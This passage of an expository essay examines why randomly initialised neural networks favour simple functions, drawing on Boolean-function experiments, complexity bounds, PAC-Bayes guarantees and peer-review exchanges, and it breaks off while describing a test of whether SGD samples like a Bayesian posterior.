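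A network's architecture and the list of all seven-bit inputs both have short descriptions, so the parameter-function map is simple enough for the derivation to apply. For labellings of 1,000 photographs, however, the map includes the photographs, which take far more than 1,000 bits to describe. The derivation still limits the probability of a labelling, but the limit depends on the labelling's complexity given the photographs. Labels that depend on what the photographs show can be simple in that sense even if they look random as a string of bits.

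### What the bound leaves open

The derivation doesn't require some outputs to be more likely than others. For example, a map that groups its input bits into pairs and outputs the XOR of each pair is simple, is nonlinear in ordinary arithmetic, and has many inputs for every output, yet all its outputs are equally likely. The argument shows only what form a bias must take if there is one, and Valle Pérez and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't prove that a map is biased.

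Some neural networks behave like the XOR map. Mingard and colleagues (2025) give a proof that the induced prior becomes uniform in the fully chaotic limit. Networks can approach this limit with tanh units and large weights, but probably not with ReLUs. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020) points out that the bound still holds as the prior approaches uniformity, but is then far above the actual probability of simple functions.

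A map can also be strongly biased without favouring simple outputs. Dingle and colleagues multiplied 32-bit strings by a fixed 32 × 32 matrix of random +1s and −1s, then replaced each negative result with 0 and every other result with 1. More than half of the inputs mapped to fewer than 0.1% of the outputs, but an output's probability had no relation to its complexity. The matrix has 1,024 random entries, so the map is much more complex than its outputs, and the details of the matrix determine which outputs are common. When they used matrices in which every row is a shifted copy of the first, simple outputs were favoured only if the first row was very simple. The calculation resembles a layer of a neural network, but its weights are fixed, whereas the parameter-function map takes the weights as its input.

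The bound is only an upper limit, so simple outputs can be improbable, as parity is in a wide ReLU network. *Multiclass classification utilising an estimated algorithmic probability prior* (2022) treats an abundance of such outputs as a signature of simplicity bias in these maps. But random inputs seldom produce them. In the kind of code that Levin's theorem uses, the sum of $2^{-K(x)}$ over all strings is at most 1, so the outputs whose probability is more than 1,000 times smaller than $2^{-K(x)}$ have a total probability below 1/1,000. *Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs* adds that the further an output lies below the bound, the simpler the inputs that produce it, and there are few simple inputs.

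The bound also does not imply that a random draw will probably be simple. Each simple output may be far more likely than each complex one, but there are so many complex outputs that together they can have most of the probability.

According to *Exploring Simplicity Bias in 1D Dynamical Systems*, it is not yet known which systems show the bias. We therefore need facts about neural networks to explain why they have it.

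### The number of 1s in the truth table

In 2019 Mingard and colleagues proved that one very simple network is biased. It is a threshold unit with $n$ inputs coded 0 and 1 and no bias term, so it outputs 1 when the weighted sum $w \cdot x$ is positive. The distribution of the weights must stay the same if any weight changes sign, as it does for a Gaussian centred on zero. Let $T$ be the number of inputs, out of $2^n$, for which the unit outputs 1. Then

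$$P(T = t) = 2^{-n} \quad \text{for } t = 0, 1, \dots, 2^n - 1.$$

With seven inputs, every count of 1s from 0 to 127 is equally likely. A function drawn uniformly from all functions nearly always has a count between 45 and 83.

The proof draws the weights in two steps, first their absolute values $a_1, \dots, a_n$ and then their signs. All $2^n$ sign patterns are equally likely. Let $A$ be the set of positions with positive weights, and treat each input $x$ as the set of positions where it has a 1. Write $s$ for the sum of the absolute values over a set. Now let $y$ be the set of positions that belong to exactly one of $x$ and $A$. Then

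$$w \cdot x = s(x \cap A) - s(x \setminus A) = s(A) - s(y).$$

So the unit outputs 1 exactly when $s(y) < s(A)$. Each set of positions is $y$ for exactly one input $x$, so $T$ is the number of sets whose sum is smaller than $s(A)$. This is the rank of $A$, counted from zero, when all the sets are sorted by their sums. Ties have probability zero, so each sign pattern gives a different rank, and each value of $T$ comes from exactly one pattern. For example, with two inputs and absolute values 1 and 3, the patterns (−,−), (+,−), (−,+) and (+,+) give $T = 0$, 1, 2 and 3.

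Each value of $T$ gets the same total probability, but far fewer functions have a very low or very high $T$ than one in the middle. Only one function has no 1s, so it gets the full $2^{-n}$, which is 1 in 32 with five inputs. The same unit can compute 370 functions with exactly sixteen 1s, which together also get 1 in 32, or about 1 in 12,000 each on average. The unit therefore favours functions with low label entropy.

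Low-entropy functions also have short formulas. A function with $t$ 1s is an OR of $t$ terms, each an AND of $n$ inputs or their negations, so it needs at most $nt - 1$ ANDs and ORs. The same limit holds if $t$ is the number of 0s instead. With seven inputs, 11 of the 128 possible values of $T$ correspond to at most five 1s or at most five 0s, so random weights give a function with at most 34 ANDs and ORs at least 8.6% of the time. Only about $10^{-30}$ of all functions have so few 1s or 0s.

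Unlike the argument from program length, this one proves that a bias exists. But it does not distinguish between functions that have the same number of 1s. Among these, a second effect makes some more likely than others, depending on the distribution of the weights. With five inputs and uniformly distributed weights, the function that copies the last input has a probability of 1 in 3,840, about three times the average for functions with sixteen 1s. With Gaussian weights, Mingard and colleagues estimate that its probability is about ten times the average.

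The theorem also depends on how the inputs are coded. If they are −1 and +1, opposite inputs get opposite outputs, so $T$ is always exactly half and there is no entropy bias. Mingard and colleagues regard this as a peculiarity of the single unit without a bias term, because the usual pattern quickly returns when they add hidden layers.

For deeper networks, they proved that adding a ReLU layer lowers the average entropy of the labels, whatever the inputs, unless all the inputs are already perfectly correlated. The proof covers infinitely wide networks without bias terms. With bias terms, the result holds if their variance is large enough or the network is already deep enough. The cause is that each layer makes the signals for different inputs more alike. If the signals for two inputs have correlation $\rho$ before a ReLU layer, then after it they have correlation

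$$\rho' = \frac{1}{\pi}\left(\sqrt{1-\rho^2} + \rho\,(\pi - \arccos\rho)\right).$$

Two initially uncorrelated inputs reach a correlation of 0.87 after ten layers, and they then get the same label 84% of the time. When labels agree more often, functions that output mostly 1s or mostly 0s become more likely. In the limit of infinite depth, the two constant functions have all the probability, so a stronger bias of this kind isn't always useful.

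### Units that a function doesn't need

Mingard and colleagues suggest why some functions with the same number of 1s are more likely than others. The weights that give a function must satisfy a set of linear conditions, and complex functions typically need more conditions, which usually leave a smaller region of parameter space. The same idea gives a simple counting argument for wide networks, because a function that needs only a few units places hardly any conditions on the rest.

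Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues (2024), in *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias*, made this count for networks with quantized weights, where each weight can take only $Q$ values, one of which is zero. They draw every weight uniformly from these values. Suppose a narrow network with $d_1^*$ hidden units can compute the target function, and consider a wider network with the same $d_0$ inputs but $d_1$ hidden units. Neither network has bias terms, and the activation function maps 0 to 0. One way for the wide network to compute the target is to contain a copy of the narrow one and give every other hidden unit an outgoing weight of zero.

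Take 100 inputs, 1,000 hidden units, a target that needs only five, and 16 possible values per weight:

| Weights in the wide network | Number | Condition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Into the five copied units | 500 | Same as in the narrow network |
| Out of the five copied units | 5 | Same as in the narrow network |
| Out of the other 995 units | 995 | Zero |
| Into the other 995 units | 99,500 | None |

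Only 1,500 of the 101,000 weights have to take particular values. The probability of the target function is therefore at least $16^{-1500}$, or $2^{-6000}$. In general,

$$P(f) \ge Q^{-(d_0 d_1^* + d_1)}.$$

If every setting of the weights gave a different function, each function would have a probability of $2^{-404{,}000}$. The five copied units could be any five of the 1,000, which raises the minimum probability of the function they compute to about $2^{-5950}$. For a function that needs all 1,000 units, every weight is fixed, so this count guarantees almost no probability.

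The program-length argument gives an upper bound on the probability of complex functions, while the redundancy count gives a lower bound on the probability of functions that a narrow network can compute. But this lower bound can be extremely small. In a network with seven inputs and 64 hidden units, where each weight has four possible values, all 64 outgoing weights are zero with probability $4^{-64} = 2^{-128}$. The lower bound for the always-0 function is therefore no higher than its probability under a uniform distribution over functions. Yet Mingard and colleagues show that this function has a probability of at least 1/128 in ReLU networks with seven inputs. Most of that probability must come from settings in which no unit is switched off, so this exact kind of redundancy can't account for the Boolean sampling results by itself.

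The amount of redundancy also depends on the architecture. In a deeper network, each copied unit must have zero weights on all the unneeded units in the layer before it. Between two hidden layers of 1,000 units, a target that needs ten units per layer fixes about 10,000 of the million weights. If each unit also has a parameter that multiplies its whole input, setting that parameter to zero switches the unit off, and Buzaglo and colleagues' count for the same pair of layers falls to about 2,100 conditions. They obtain similar results for convolutional networks, counting channels instead of units.

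With continuous weights, an exact match or an exact zero has probability zero, so Buzaglo and colleagues need a different argument. They assume that the training inputs keep a minimum angle from the boundaries where the narrow network's units change their response, so small changes to the weights don't change the labels on the training set. They prove this version only for networks with one hidden layer and a variant of the ReLU. With Gaussian data, they found that the angle was close to the limit of numerical precision, so the result was no better than the one for quantized weights.

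The general principle, as Berchenko (2024) describes it in *Simplicity Bias in Overparameterized Machine Learning*, is that building an object by uniformly random choices does not make all the possible objects equally likely. For example, a random decision tree can be built by tossing a coin at each node to decide whether to stop. If the tree stops there, the node gets a random label of 0 or 1, and otherwise it splits on a randomly chosen input. With two inputs, the always-0 function has a probability of at least 1/4, because the tree can stop at once with label 0. The smallest tree for XOR needs three splits and four correctly labelled ends, which has a probability of 1 in 8,192. Berchenko argues that the source of the bias differs between wide, shallow networks and deep, narrow ones, so a single count of spare units may not explain both.

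### Small weights and short programs

Training often includes weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at each step. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, relates the size of the weights directly to program length. The theorem concerns looped transformers, which apply the same layer again and again and can extend their working memory without limit, so they can carry out any computation. Each weight is a multiple of a fixed step $\delta$, up to a maximum size. For a network with weights $\theta_1, \theta_2, \dots$, take the sum of $|\theta_i/\delta|^p$ over all the weights, for some fixed $p \ge 1$ (with $p = 2$, a sum of squares). This sum grows with the weights' norm, which measures their overall size. Let $W(f)$ be the smallest sum among all such networks that compute $f$. Musat proved that

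$$W(f) \cdot \frac{\log_2 K(f)}{K(f)} \to 1 \quad \text{as } K(f) \to \infty.$$

For a complex function, the smallest possible sum is therefore roughly $K(f)$ divided by $\log_2 K(f)$.

One half of the proof turns a network into a program. Every nonzero weight adds at least 1 to the sum, so a network with a small norm has few nonzero weights. Once unused units are removed, a program can list the $N$ remaining weights using about $\log_2 N$ bits each, most of which record the weight's position in the network. The function's Kolmogorov complexity is therefore at most about $N \log_2 N$.

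The other half of the argument turns a program into a network. A program of $m$ bits can be stored in the positions of about $m/\log_2 m$ nonzero entries in a large, otherwise zero matrix. A small circuit converts these positions back into bits, and the rest of the network runs the program as a universal machine would. Both halves give the same leading term.

The agreement can require very long programs to appear. For a program of a million bits, the formula gives about 50,000 nonzero weights of size $\delta$, but the matrix in the proof needs about 375,000. A better construction might narrow the gap at that size, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that one exists.

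Weight decay adds a penalty on the norm to the error on the data. The theorem implies that, if this penalty has the right strength for the task, the global optimum of the training objective compresses the data asymptotically as well as the most probable function under a prior proportional to $2^{-K(f)}$. Musat doesn't show that gradient descent finds this optimum, and most networks in use are not looped. For ordinary residual networks, Musat cites a related result by Jacot that connects the norm with the size of a binary circuit.

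When a network has many Gaussian random weights, almost no draws come near zero, even though the density is highest there. A vector of $d$ such weights with variance $\sigma^2$ has a squared length close to $d\sigma^2$ when $d$ is large. The peak in density therefore does not imply that Gaussian weights favour short programs. Musat examines independent draws in ever larger looped transformers and finds two cases. If the expected number of nonzero weights grows without limit, the probability of a small norm goes to zero. If it stays finite, almost every network never outputs anything. It is not known whether priors in the first case could still favour short programs in some other way.

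So the theorem supports weight decay as a preference for simplicity, but it doesn't explain the induced prior. In a ReLU network without bias terms, weight size can't explain it, because multiplying all the weights by 100 leaves every label unchanged.

### Is this a version of Solomonoff's prior?

The random programs in Levin's theorem go back to Ray Solomonoff, who in the 1960s proposed using their output probabilities as a prior for predicting any sequence. The predictor can't be computed, but its predictions converge to the right ones for every sequence that a computer can generate. Mingard and colleagues see a qualitative similarity between Solomonoff's method and neural networks, since both allow every hypothesis but favour simpler ones exponentially. They suggest exploring the connection further.

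In *Solomonoff Induction*, Sterkenburg (2026) doubts that the connection explains anything. Every probability distribution corresponds to a code in which likely items have short codewords. Dingle and colleagues' derivation uses one example, but one can build such a code for any map. Any predictor therefore favours simple hypotheses in some sense of "simple", so saying only that a network does so is uninformative.

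Sterkenburg also argues that Solomonoff's convergence guarantee comes from giving some weight to every computable possibility, not from preferring short programs. Any predictor that a computer can run loses this guarantee, yet any such predictor counts as an approximation to Solomonoff's, given a suitable choice of universal machine and limits on its running time. Calling the induced prior a proxy for the universal prior therefore gives no reason to expect networks to generalize. Sterkenburg accepts that a match between the prior and real data may be significant, but considers it only a starting point for asking which data the bias suits.

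The best reply is that researchers didn't derive their complexity measures from the networks' probabilities. LZ complexity dates from 1976, and its correlation with probability could have failed, as it did for the random matrix. Probability also correlates with the size of the smallest Boolean expression and with two measures based on changes to the input. These measures overlap, so they are not fully independent tests, but the bias is clearly not an artefact of LZ. The claim is also testable, since it fails for some maps and for networks in the chaotic limit.

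This reply defends the measured bias, but not the link to Solomonoff. A program for parity on $n$ bits has to specify little more than $n$, so parity's probability under Solomonoff's prior falls no faster than a power of $n$, whereas in wide random ReLU networks it falls exponentially. Solomonoff's guarantees therefore don't carry over to neural networks.

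## Is the bias strong enough to explain generalization?

A random network can be biased towards individual simple functions and still be more likely to compute a complex one, because there are so many more complex functions. Whether a simple function is more likely overall depends on how strong the bias is.

Suppose that about $2^K$ functions have complexity $K$, up to a maximum of 128 bits for truth tables with seven inputs. Suppose also that each function's probability is proportional to $2^{-aK}$, where $a$ is the strength of the bias. The total probability at complexity $K$, called the complexity prior, is then

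$$P(K) \propto 2^K \times 2^{-aK} = 2^{(1-a)K}.$$

| Strength $a$ | One function with $K=28$, relative to one with $K=128$ | All functions with $K=28$, relative to all with $K=128$ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (uniform) | equally likely | $2^{-100}$ |
| 0.8 | $2^{80}$ times as likely | $2^{-20}$ |
| 1 | $2^{100}$ times as likely | equal |
| 1.2 | $2^{120}$ times as likely | $2^{20}$ |

With $a = 0.8$, a function with $K = 28$ is about $10^{24}$ times as likely as one with $K = 128$. But the total probability of all functions with $K = 128$ is about a million times that of all functions with $K = 28$, and about 94% of random networks compute a function from the top 20 complexity levels. With $a = 1$, the complexity prior is flat, and those 20 levels have 16% of the probability.

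Zipf's law gives a flat $P(K)$ if functions are ranked from simplest to most complex. Functions with complexity $K$ then have ranks from about $2^K$ to $2^{K+1}$, and adding up their probabilities, $1/(r \ln N)$ at rank $r$, gives $\ln 2/\ln N$, or 1/128, for every $K$. In real networks, ranking functions by probability only roughly matches ranking them by complexity, so Zipf's law makes a flat $P(K)$ plausible but doesn't prove it. Dingle and colleagues' formula gives $a = 0.85$, but this isn't evidence of a weaker bias, because LZ scores differ from program lengths. A typical random truth table has only 128 bits but an LZ score of about 150, so the number of functions grows more slowly than $2^K$ on the LZ scale, and a slope below 1 can still cancel that growth.

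How much does the strength matter for learning? Suppose a network has to learn a target function of complexity $K$ from $m$ examples. Most complex functions look like coin tosses, so those that fit all $m$ labels by luck have a total probability of about $2^{-m}$. The target fits for certain. When $a$ is between 0 and 1, its prior probability is roughly $2^{-aK-(1-a)128}$, so it outweighs the lucky functions once

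$$m > aK + (1-a) \times 128.$$

For a target with $K = 28$, that is about 28 examples if $a = 1$, 48 if $a = 0.8$, and all 128 if $a = 0$. These counts are rough because they leave out a few extra examples and ignore functions that are nearly right.

For a larger problem, the number of possible inputs replaces the 128. With a million possible inputs and $a = 0.99$, the second term alone is 10,000 examples. The possible photographs far outnumber any training set, so a network could learn nothing from photographs if a prior of this form were even slightly too weak. A bias that is too strong does less harm, because when $a$ is greater than 1, the target needs about $aK$ examples, however many inputs there are. Real priors need not follow a single value of $a$, but the calculation shows why "simple functions are more likely" is not enough to explain generalization.

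### Weakening the bias on purpose

Mingard and colleagues (2025) varied the strength of the bias to test whether it affects generalization. Earlier studies had found that networks were biased and that they generalized, but those studies could hardly vary the bias, so some other property of the networks might have caused the generalization.

The experiments used fully connected tanh networks with seven Boolean inputs and ten layers of 40 units, and varied the scale of the initial weights, $\sigma_w$, from 1 to 8. When $\sigma_w$ is large, small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer, a regime physicists call chaotic. In the fully chaotic limit, the prior is uniform and the outputs for any two different inputs are uncorrelated, but a ten-layer network with $\sigma_w = 8$ gets only partway to that limit.

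They drew 100 million random networks at each setting. With $\sigma_w = 1$, $P(K)$ was nearly flat, and the prior closely resembled that of ReLU networks. With $\sigma_w = 8$, $P(K)$ rose steeply with complexity, but they estimated that the simplest functions were still about $10^{25}$ times as likely as the average function. Since $10^{25}$ is about $2^{83}$, $a \approx 83/128 \approx 0.65$ in the idealized calculation. The total probability at $K = 128$ would then be about 34 billion times that at $K = 28$.

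The $10^{25}$ figure is an extrapolation, because no function appeared twice in the sample at $\sigma_w = 8$. The 2023 version of the paper supports it with results from five-input networks, which have only 4.3 billion possible functions. The constant functions did appear in that sample, and $P(K)$ again grew exponentially.

Mingard and colleagues then trained 1,000 networks on each target function, using targets of different complexity. They trained each network on 64 of the 128 inputs, stopped when it got every training label right, and tested it on the other 64. They used a variant of SGD that more often samples the examples the network is currently getting wrong.

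On simple targets, the networks with $\sigma_w = 8$ made far more errors than those with $\sigma_w = 1$. On very complex targets, both did poorly. The unbiased learner, which picks uniformly from the functions that fit the training data, was at chance throughout. With $\sigma_w = 1$, the function the networks learned most often was usually simpler than the target, while with $\sigma_w = 8$ they typically learned functions more complex than the target.

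A further test discarded every learned function above a complexity limit. With 100 training examples, the unbiased learner did best when the limit equalled the target's complexity, and its error grew roughly linearly as the limit rose further. For the networks with $\sigma_w = 1$, raising the limit above the target's complexity made little difference. In 10,000 samples, these networks never learned a function with an LZ complexity above about 70, and the networks with $\sigma_w = 8$ never learned one below that. A nearly flat $P(K)$ thus had much the same effect as an explicit limit, without requiring the target's complexity to be known in advance.

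### Predicting what the networks learn

Mingard and colleagues then tried to predict the complexity of the learned functions from the prior. A function that is wrong on a fraction $\epsilon$ of inputs fits $m$ random examples with a probability of about $(1-\epsilon)^m$. With 64 examples, this is about 0.1% for a function that is wrong on a tenth of the inputs, and about $5 \times 10^{-20}$ for one that is wrong on half. The predicted distribution over complexities, averaged over training sets, is

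$$P(K|S) \propto P(K)\,\big(1-\epsilon(K)\big)^m.$$

For each complexity, they averaged the last factor over the five functions closest to the target. This factor depends only on the data, and its peak near the target's complexity gets sharper as $m$ grows. $P(K)$ depends only on the network, and they measured it before any training.

The predictions captured the main features of the distributions produced by training across several targets, several training-set sizes and both weight scales. Using one or 50 functions instead of five changed little. With a flat $P(K)$, the data determine where the distribution peaks. With $\sigma_w = 8$, the prior rises steeply towards complex functions, and a few training examples are not enough to offset that rise.

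The formula is cruder than Bayes' rule because it represents all the functions at a given complexity by a handful of the best ones, a step the paper justifies mainly by its success. But the formula does not include SGD, so the agreement is evidence that the prior and the data determine most of the outcome in this system.

### Images

The image experiments used fully connected tanh networks with 200 units per layer, trained by ordinary SGD until they classified every training image correctly. The training sets had 1,000 images from MNIST or 5,000 from CIFAR-10. Test error rose with both weight scale and depth, and increasing either one moves a tanh network further into the chaotic regime.

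Mingard and colleagues measured the complexity prior by drawing 20,000 sets of parameters and calculating the critical sample ratio of each network on 1,000 MNIST images. Raising $\sigma_w$ from 1 to 2 in a ten-layer network made complex functions much more likely. When they made the MNIST targets more complex by randomizing 25% or 50% of the training labels, the more strongly biased networks lost part of their advantage, as they had on complex Boolean targets.

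These results show the same pattern as the Boolean ones but are a less complete test. There are far too many possible labellings to calculate the likelihood term, so Mingard and colleagues could not predict what the trained networks would compute. Instead, they argue from the similar patterns that the same principles apply.

### What else does the weight scale change?

Raising $\sigma_w$ changes both the prior and the training dynamics. With large weights, most tanh units are on the flat parts of their curve, where gradients are small. Training also starts from a more complex function, and SGD might stop at a nearby function that fits the data. Either effect could harm generalization even if the volumes of parameter space didn't matter.

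ReLU networks provide a partial control, because their prior hardly changes with $\sigma_w$. A referee asked how well they generalize at different weight scales, and the answer is in the *Peer Review File* that the journal, *Nature Communications*, published with the paper. It depends on the loss:

- With cross-entropy loss, which penalizes a network for giving the correct label a low probability, ReLU networks still did well at large $\sigma_w$. The main experiments used this loss.
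- With mean squared error, which penalizes the distance between the output and a target value of −1 or +1, a larger $\sigma_w$ made both ReLU and tanh networks generalize worse.

So weight scale can do harm without changing the prior much. Mingard and colleagues attribute this to the last layer, whose scale matters more when the outputs have to match particular values. The cross-entropy result supports their explanation of the main experiment, but it can't rule out a training problem specific to tanh, because it comes from ReLU networks, whose units don't flatten out at large positive inputs.

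The successful predictions are stronger evidence at $\sigma_w = 1$ than at $\sigma_w = 8$, because at $\sigma_w = 1$ the learned complexity followed the target's, as the formula predicted. At $\sigma_w = 8$, a network that started at a complex function and barely moved would also end up with a complex function. Fitting the tanh networks at each weight scale without gradient descent would be a cleaner test.

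### Do seven bits say anything about real networks?

One of the anonymous referees rejected the whole approach, arguing that the networks people use don't learn Boolean functions and that nobody uses ten layers of 40 units on seven binary inputs. The referee considered the image experiments too preliminary to extend the result to networks used in practice, and thought an accurate title would have restricted the claim to this one small network.

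In the *Peer Review File*, Mingard and colleagues reply that they chose a small system deliberately. They compare it to the Ising model, which represents a magnet as a grid of arrows that each point up or down. Real magnets are much more complicated, but physicists learned a great deal about magnetism from this model. The seven-bit network can express all $2^{128}$ functions and can easily be made to overfit, so the question of why networks usually don't overfit applies fully to it. They had also calculated posteriors for the infinite-width limit and found very similar results.

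The referee was not persuaded. Mingard and colleagues then added an experiment on Boolean functions of 128 variables. There are $2^{128}$ possible inputs and $2^{2^{128}}$ such functions. Ordinary networks generalized on simple targets but not on complex ones, and networks with a slightly larger $\sigma_w$ did not generalize at all. These results fit the rough count above, in which a bias that is slightly too weak requires more examples as the number of possible inputs grows.

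Another referee liked the simplified system but wanted a statistical comparison of the predicted and observed distributions, which Mingard and colleagues added. The editor brought in a new referee, who considered the Boolean analysis sound but asked whether the question was still open. In the infinite-width limit, networks are equivalent to kernel methods, and existing theory can calculate their error from how well the target matches the patterns the kernel learns most easily. Mingard and colleagues answered that this theory doesn't explain why a network and a task match. They argued that explaining the match also requires considering the functions the network could have learned but didn't. The new referee recommended publication.

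I accept the method, but I share the sceptical referee's doubts about how far the result extends. The Ising model is a good guide to real magnets near the temperature at which they lose their magnetism, because very different materials behave alike there, and physicists know why. Nobody has shown that networks of different sizes and architectures behave alike in this way. The Boolean experiments show that a strong bias towards simple functions can be too weak for good generalization, but they don't show how much of the performance of a large image classifier or language model comes from the prior.

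### No prior suits every target

The no-free-lunch theorems for supervised learning show that all learning algorithms have the same error on inputs outside the training set when averaged over all possible targets. With two labels, that error is one half. If a network's bias helps it beat chance on simple targets, the network must therefore do worse than chance on some others.

A bias toward simple functions can raise the error on other functions only slightly. With $2^K$ functions at each complexity $K$, only about one function in a million is 20 or more bits simpler than the maximum. A learner could make no errors on these and have an average error of 50.00005% on the rest. The increase is sometimes larger for a particular function, such as parity. In the 2023 version of their paper, Mingard and colleagues trained networks on parity with five inputs, using 16 of the 32 possible examples,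 and the networks did worse than random guessing on the other 16. With seven inputs and 100 of the 128 examples, they generalized well.

Simplicity bias can explain generalization only if real data are simple. As evidence that they are, Mingard and colleagues cite estimates that MNIST images, which have 784 pixels, vary along only about 15 dimensions, and that CIFAR-10 images, which have 3,072 values, vary along about 35. This is weak evidence that the labels are simple, because the images would have the same dimension if the labels were random. The marginal likelihood $P(S)$ is a better measure of how well the bias matches the data, because it depends on both the images and the labels.

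### From marginal likelihood to a guarantee

PAC-Bayes theory turns $P(S)$ into an upper limit on test error. (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct".) Let $\epsilon(f)$ be the error of the function $f$ on new inputs, and let the training set $S$ consist of $m$ independent examples. The limit follows in three steps:

1. The function $f$ fits $S$ with probability $(1-\epsilon(f))^m$. Take a quantity that equals $(1-\epsilon(f))^{-m}$ when $f$ fits and 0 when it doesn't. Its average over random training sets is 1, or 0 for a function that is always wrong. If we weight these quantities by the prior $P(f)$ and add them up over all functions, the average of the sum is at most 1.
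2. A quantity that is never negative and has an average of at most 1 exceeds $1/\delta$ with probability at most $\delta$. So with probability at least $1-\delta$, the weighted sum for the actual training set is no more than $1/\delta$.
3. Dividing the sum by $P(S)$ turns the prior weights into posterior weights. The posterior average of $(1-\epsilon(f))^{-m}$ is therefore at most $1/(\delta P(S))$. Because this expression is a convex function of the error, the same limit holds for $(1-\bar\epsilon)^{-m}$, where $\bar\epsilon$ is the posterior average of the error.

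Taking logarithms gives

$$-\ln(1-\bar\epsilon) \le \frac{\ln\frac{1}{P(S)} + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}}{m}.$$

Valle Pérez and colleagues use a slightly looser version, with $\ln(2m/\delta)$ in place of $\ln(1/\delta)$ and $m-1$ in place of $m$.

An unbiased learner labels $m$ examples correctly with probability $P(S) = 2^{-m}$. The right-hand side is then just over $\ln 2$, so the bound on the error is about one half, which is no better than guessing. In general, when $m$ is large, the bound is close to $1 - P(S)^{1/m}$, where $P(S)^{1/m}$ is the probability per label (0.5 for the unbiased learner).

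In 2018, Valle Pérez and colleagues calculated the bound for three image collections, including Fashion-MNIST, which consists of small pictures of clothing. They used 10,000 training examples from each and merged the ten classes into two groups of five, so random guessing is right 50% of the time. The last column below comes from solving their version of the bound for $P(S)$.

| Data | Network | Test error | Bound | Implied $P(S)$, roughly |
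| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | convolutional | 0.023 | 0.134 | $10^{-620}$ |
| MNIST | fully connected | 0.031 | 0.169 | $10^{-800}$ |
| Fashion-MNIST | convolutional | 0.071 | 0.175 | $10^{-830}$ |
| Fashion-MNIST | fully connected | 0.070 | 0.188 | $10^{-900}$ |
| CIFAR-10 | convolutional | 0.320 | 0.485 | $10^{-2880}$ |
| CIFAR-10 | fully connected | 0.341 | 0.518 | $10^{-3160}$ |

For coin tosses, $P(S)$ is $2^{-10000}$, or about $10^{-3010}$. A random convolutional network is about $10^{2390}$ times as likely to label the MNIST images correctly, with a probability of about 0.87 per label. When Valle Pérez and colleagues randomized a growing share of the labels, $P(S)$ fell by many orders of magnitude, and the bound rose along with the true error.

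For MNIST, the prior alone guarantees an error far below chance, though the bound is almost six times the actual error. For CIFAR-10, it guarantees almost nothing. The convolutional network's probability per label is only about 0.52, and the fully connected network's $P(S)$ is lower than the probability of producing the same labels by tossing coins, yet both networks classified about two thirds of new images correctly. We can't tell from the CIFAR-10 figures whether the bias is strong enough, because the true error may be well below a loose bound.

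The approximations also matter more for CIFAR-10. With a 10% error in the logarithm of $P(S)$, about as large as the gap between the two approximation methods, the convolutional network's MNIST bound would still lie between about 0.12 and 0.15. For CIFAR-10, the same error would change $P(S)$ by almost 290 orders of magnitude, more than twice the margin by which the convolutional network's $P(S)$ exceeds the probability of producing the same labels by coin tosses.

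The bounds also depend on the variances chosen for the random weights and bias terms. Valle Pérez and colleagues measured the variance of the weights after SGD training and found it about ten times smaller than the values used for the table. With the measured variances, every bound was above 50%. They note that the measured variances may not be the right ones for the prior, and that SGD may favour better solutions than random sampling does.

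Picking the best of 100 settings would add only $\ln 100 \approx 4.6$ to the bound's numerator, which is about 1,400 for MNIST, so the choice hardly affects the guarantee. But it weakens the explanation, because the prior that gives a good bound may not be the one that describes training.

The derivation of the bound does not assume simplicity. A prior concentrated on a few very complicated functions would get the same guarantee if those functions fitted the data. The bound is tighter when the prior matches the data better, and simplicity bias is a proposed reason for the match.

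### The guarantee for guess-and-check

The bound holds for networks drawn from the Bayesian posterior, so applying it to SGD requires assuming that SGD finds functions with similar probabilities. Guess-and-check doesn't need this assumption, because drawing random parameters until a network fits the training set samples exactly from the posterior.

There is also a more direct argument. Each random network is independent of the training set, so one with an error above $\epsilon$ fits all $m$ examples with probability at most $(1-\epsilon)^m$. The probability that this happens at least once in $T$ draws is at most $T(1-\epsilon)^m$. If we fix $T$ in advance and a network that fits turns up within $T$ draws, then, except with probability $\delta$, its error satisfies

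$$-\ln(1-\epsilon) \le \frac{\ln T + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}}{m}.$$

For example, if a search limited to a million draws finds a network that fits 100 examples, that network's error is at most about 17%, with 99% confidence. Guessing all 100 labels correctly by coin toss would take about $10^{30}$ attempts, so finding a fit this quickly is evidence that the prior suits the data. The expected number of draws is $1/P(S)$, which is why the formula resembles the PAC-Bayes bound.

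We can bound the missing probability, $P(S)$, using Buzaglo and colleagues' count of redundant weights. In the example with 1,000 hidden units, a target that needs only five has a prior probability of at least about $2^{-5950}$. Since the target fits every training set it labels, $P(S)$ is at least that large. With 100,000 examples, the PAC-Bayes bound then limits the average error of guess-and-check to about 4%, even though the network has 101,000 weights. If every setting of the weights gave a different function and all were equally likely, the target's probability would be only $2^{-404000}$, and the bound would be 94%, too high to be useful.

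Neither guarantee makes guess-and-check a practical way to train a network. Fitting the 10,000 MNIST images in the table would take about $10^{620}$ draws, so experiments with guess-and-check have to use much smaller training sets.

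## Does gradient descent find functions in proportion to the prior?

The PAC-Bayes bound covers networks trained by SGD only if SGD ends at each function about as often as the posterior predicts:

$$P_{SGD}(f|S) \approx P_B(f|S)$$

If gradient descent finds functions in proportion to the induced prior, then that prior and the training data largely determine what training produces, and SGD is only a fast way to find a typical zero-error network. But SGD starts at one random point, moves downhill and may stop as soon as it reaches zero error, rather than sampling from the posterior. It could therefore favour functions that lie near typical starting points, regardless of how much of parameter space they fill.

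Valle Pérez and colleagues made a first comparison on a seven-bit Boolean target with an LZ complexity of 84. Two variants of SGD found functions with probabilities close to those of the posterior, though there were also signs that SGD sometimes departs from it. Mingard, Valle Pérez and two co-authors ran a much larger test in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*

### Counting what training finds

Estimating how often training finds a function requires finding the same function more than once. The researchers therefore defined a function by the labels a network assigns to a small test set, usually 100 images. All the networks in an experiment fitted the same training set, so only their test labels could differ. With two classes and 100 test images, there are about $10^{30}$ possible functions.

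For each training run, they drew new initial parameters, trained the network until it first finished a pass through the data with every training label correct, and recorded the labels it predicted on the test set. They repeated this between 10,000 and a million times per experiment. They estimated the optimiser probability of each labelling as the share of runs that produced it.

They estimated the posterior with the Gaussian-process approximation, using a different method for each loss. For mean squared error, there is an exact formula for the distribution of a very wide network's outputs on the test images, given the training labels and a small allowance for noise. They sampled outputs from this distribution and kept only the signs. Cross-entropy has no such formula, so they used expectation propagation to approximate $P(f)$ and $P(S)$, then divided the first by the second.

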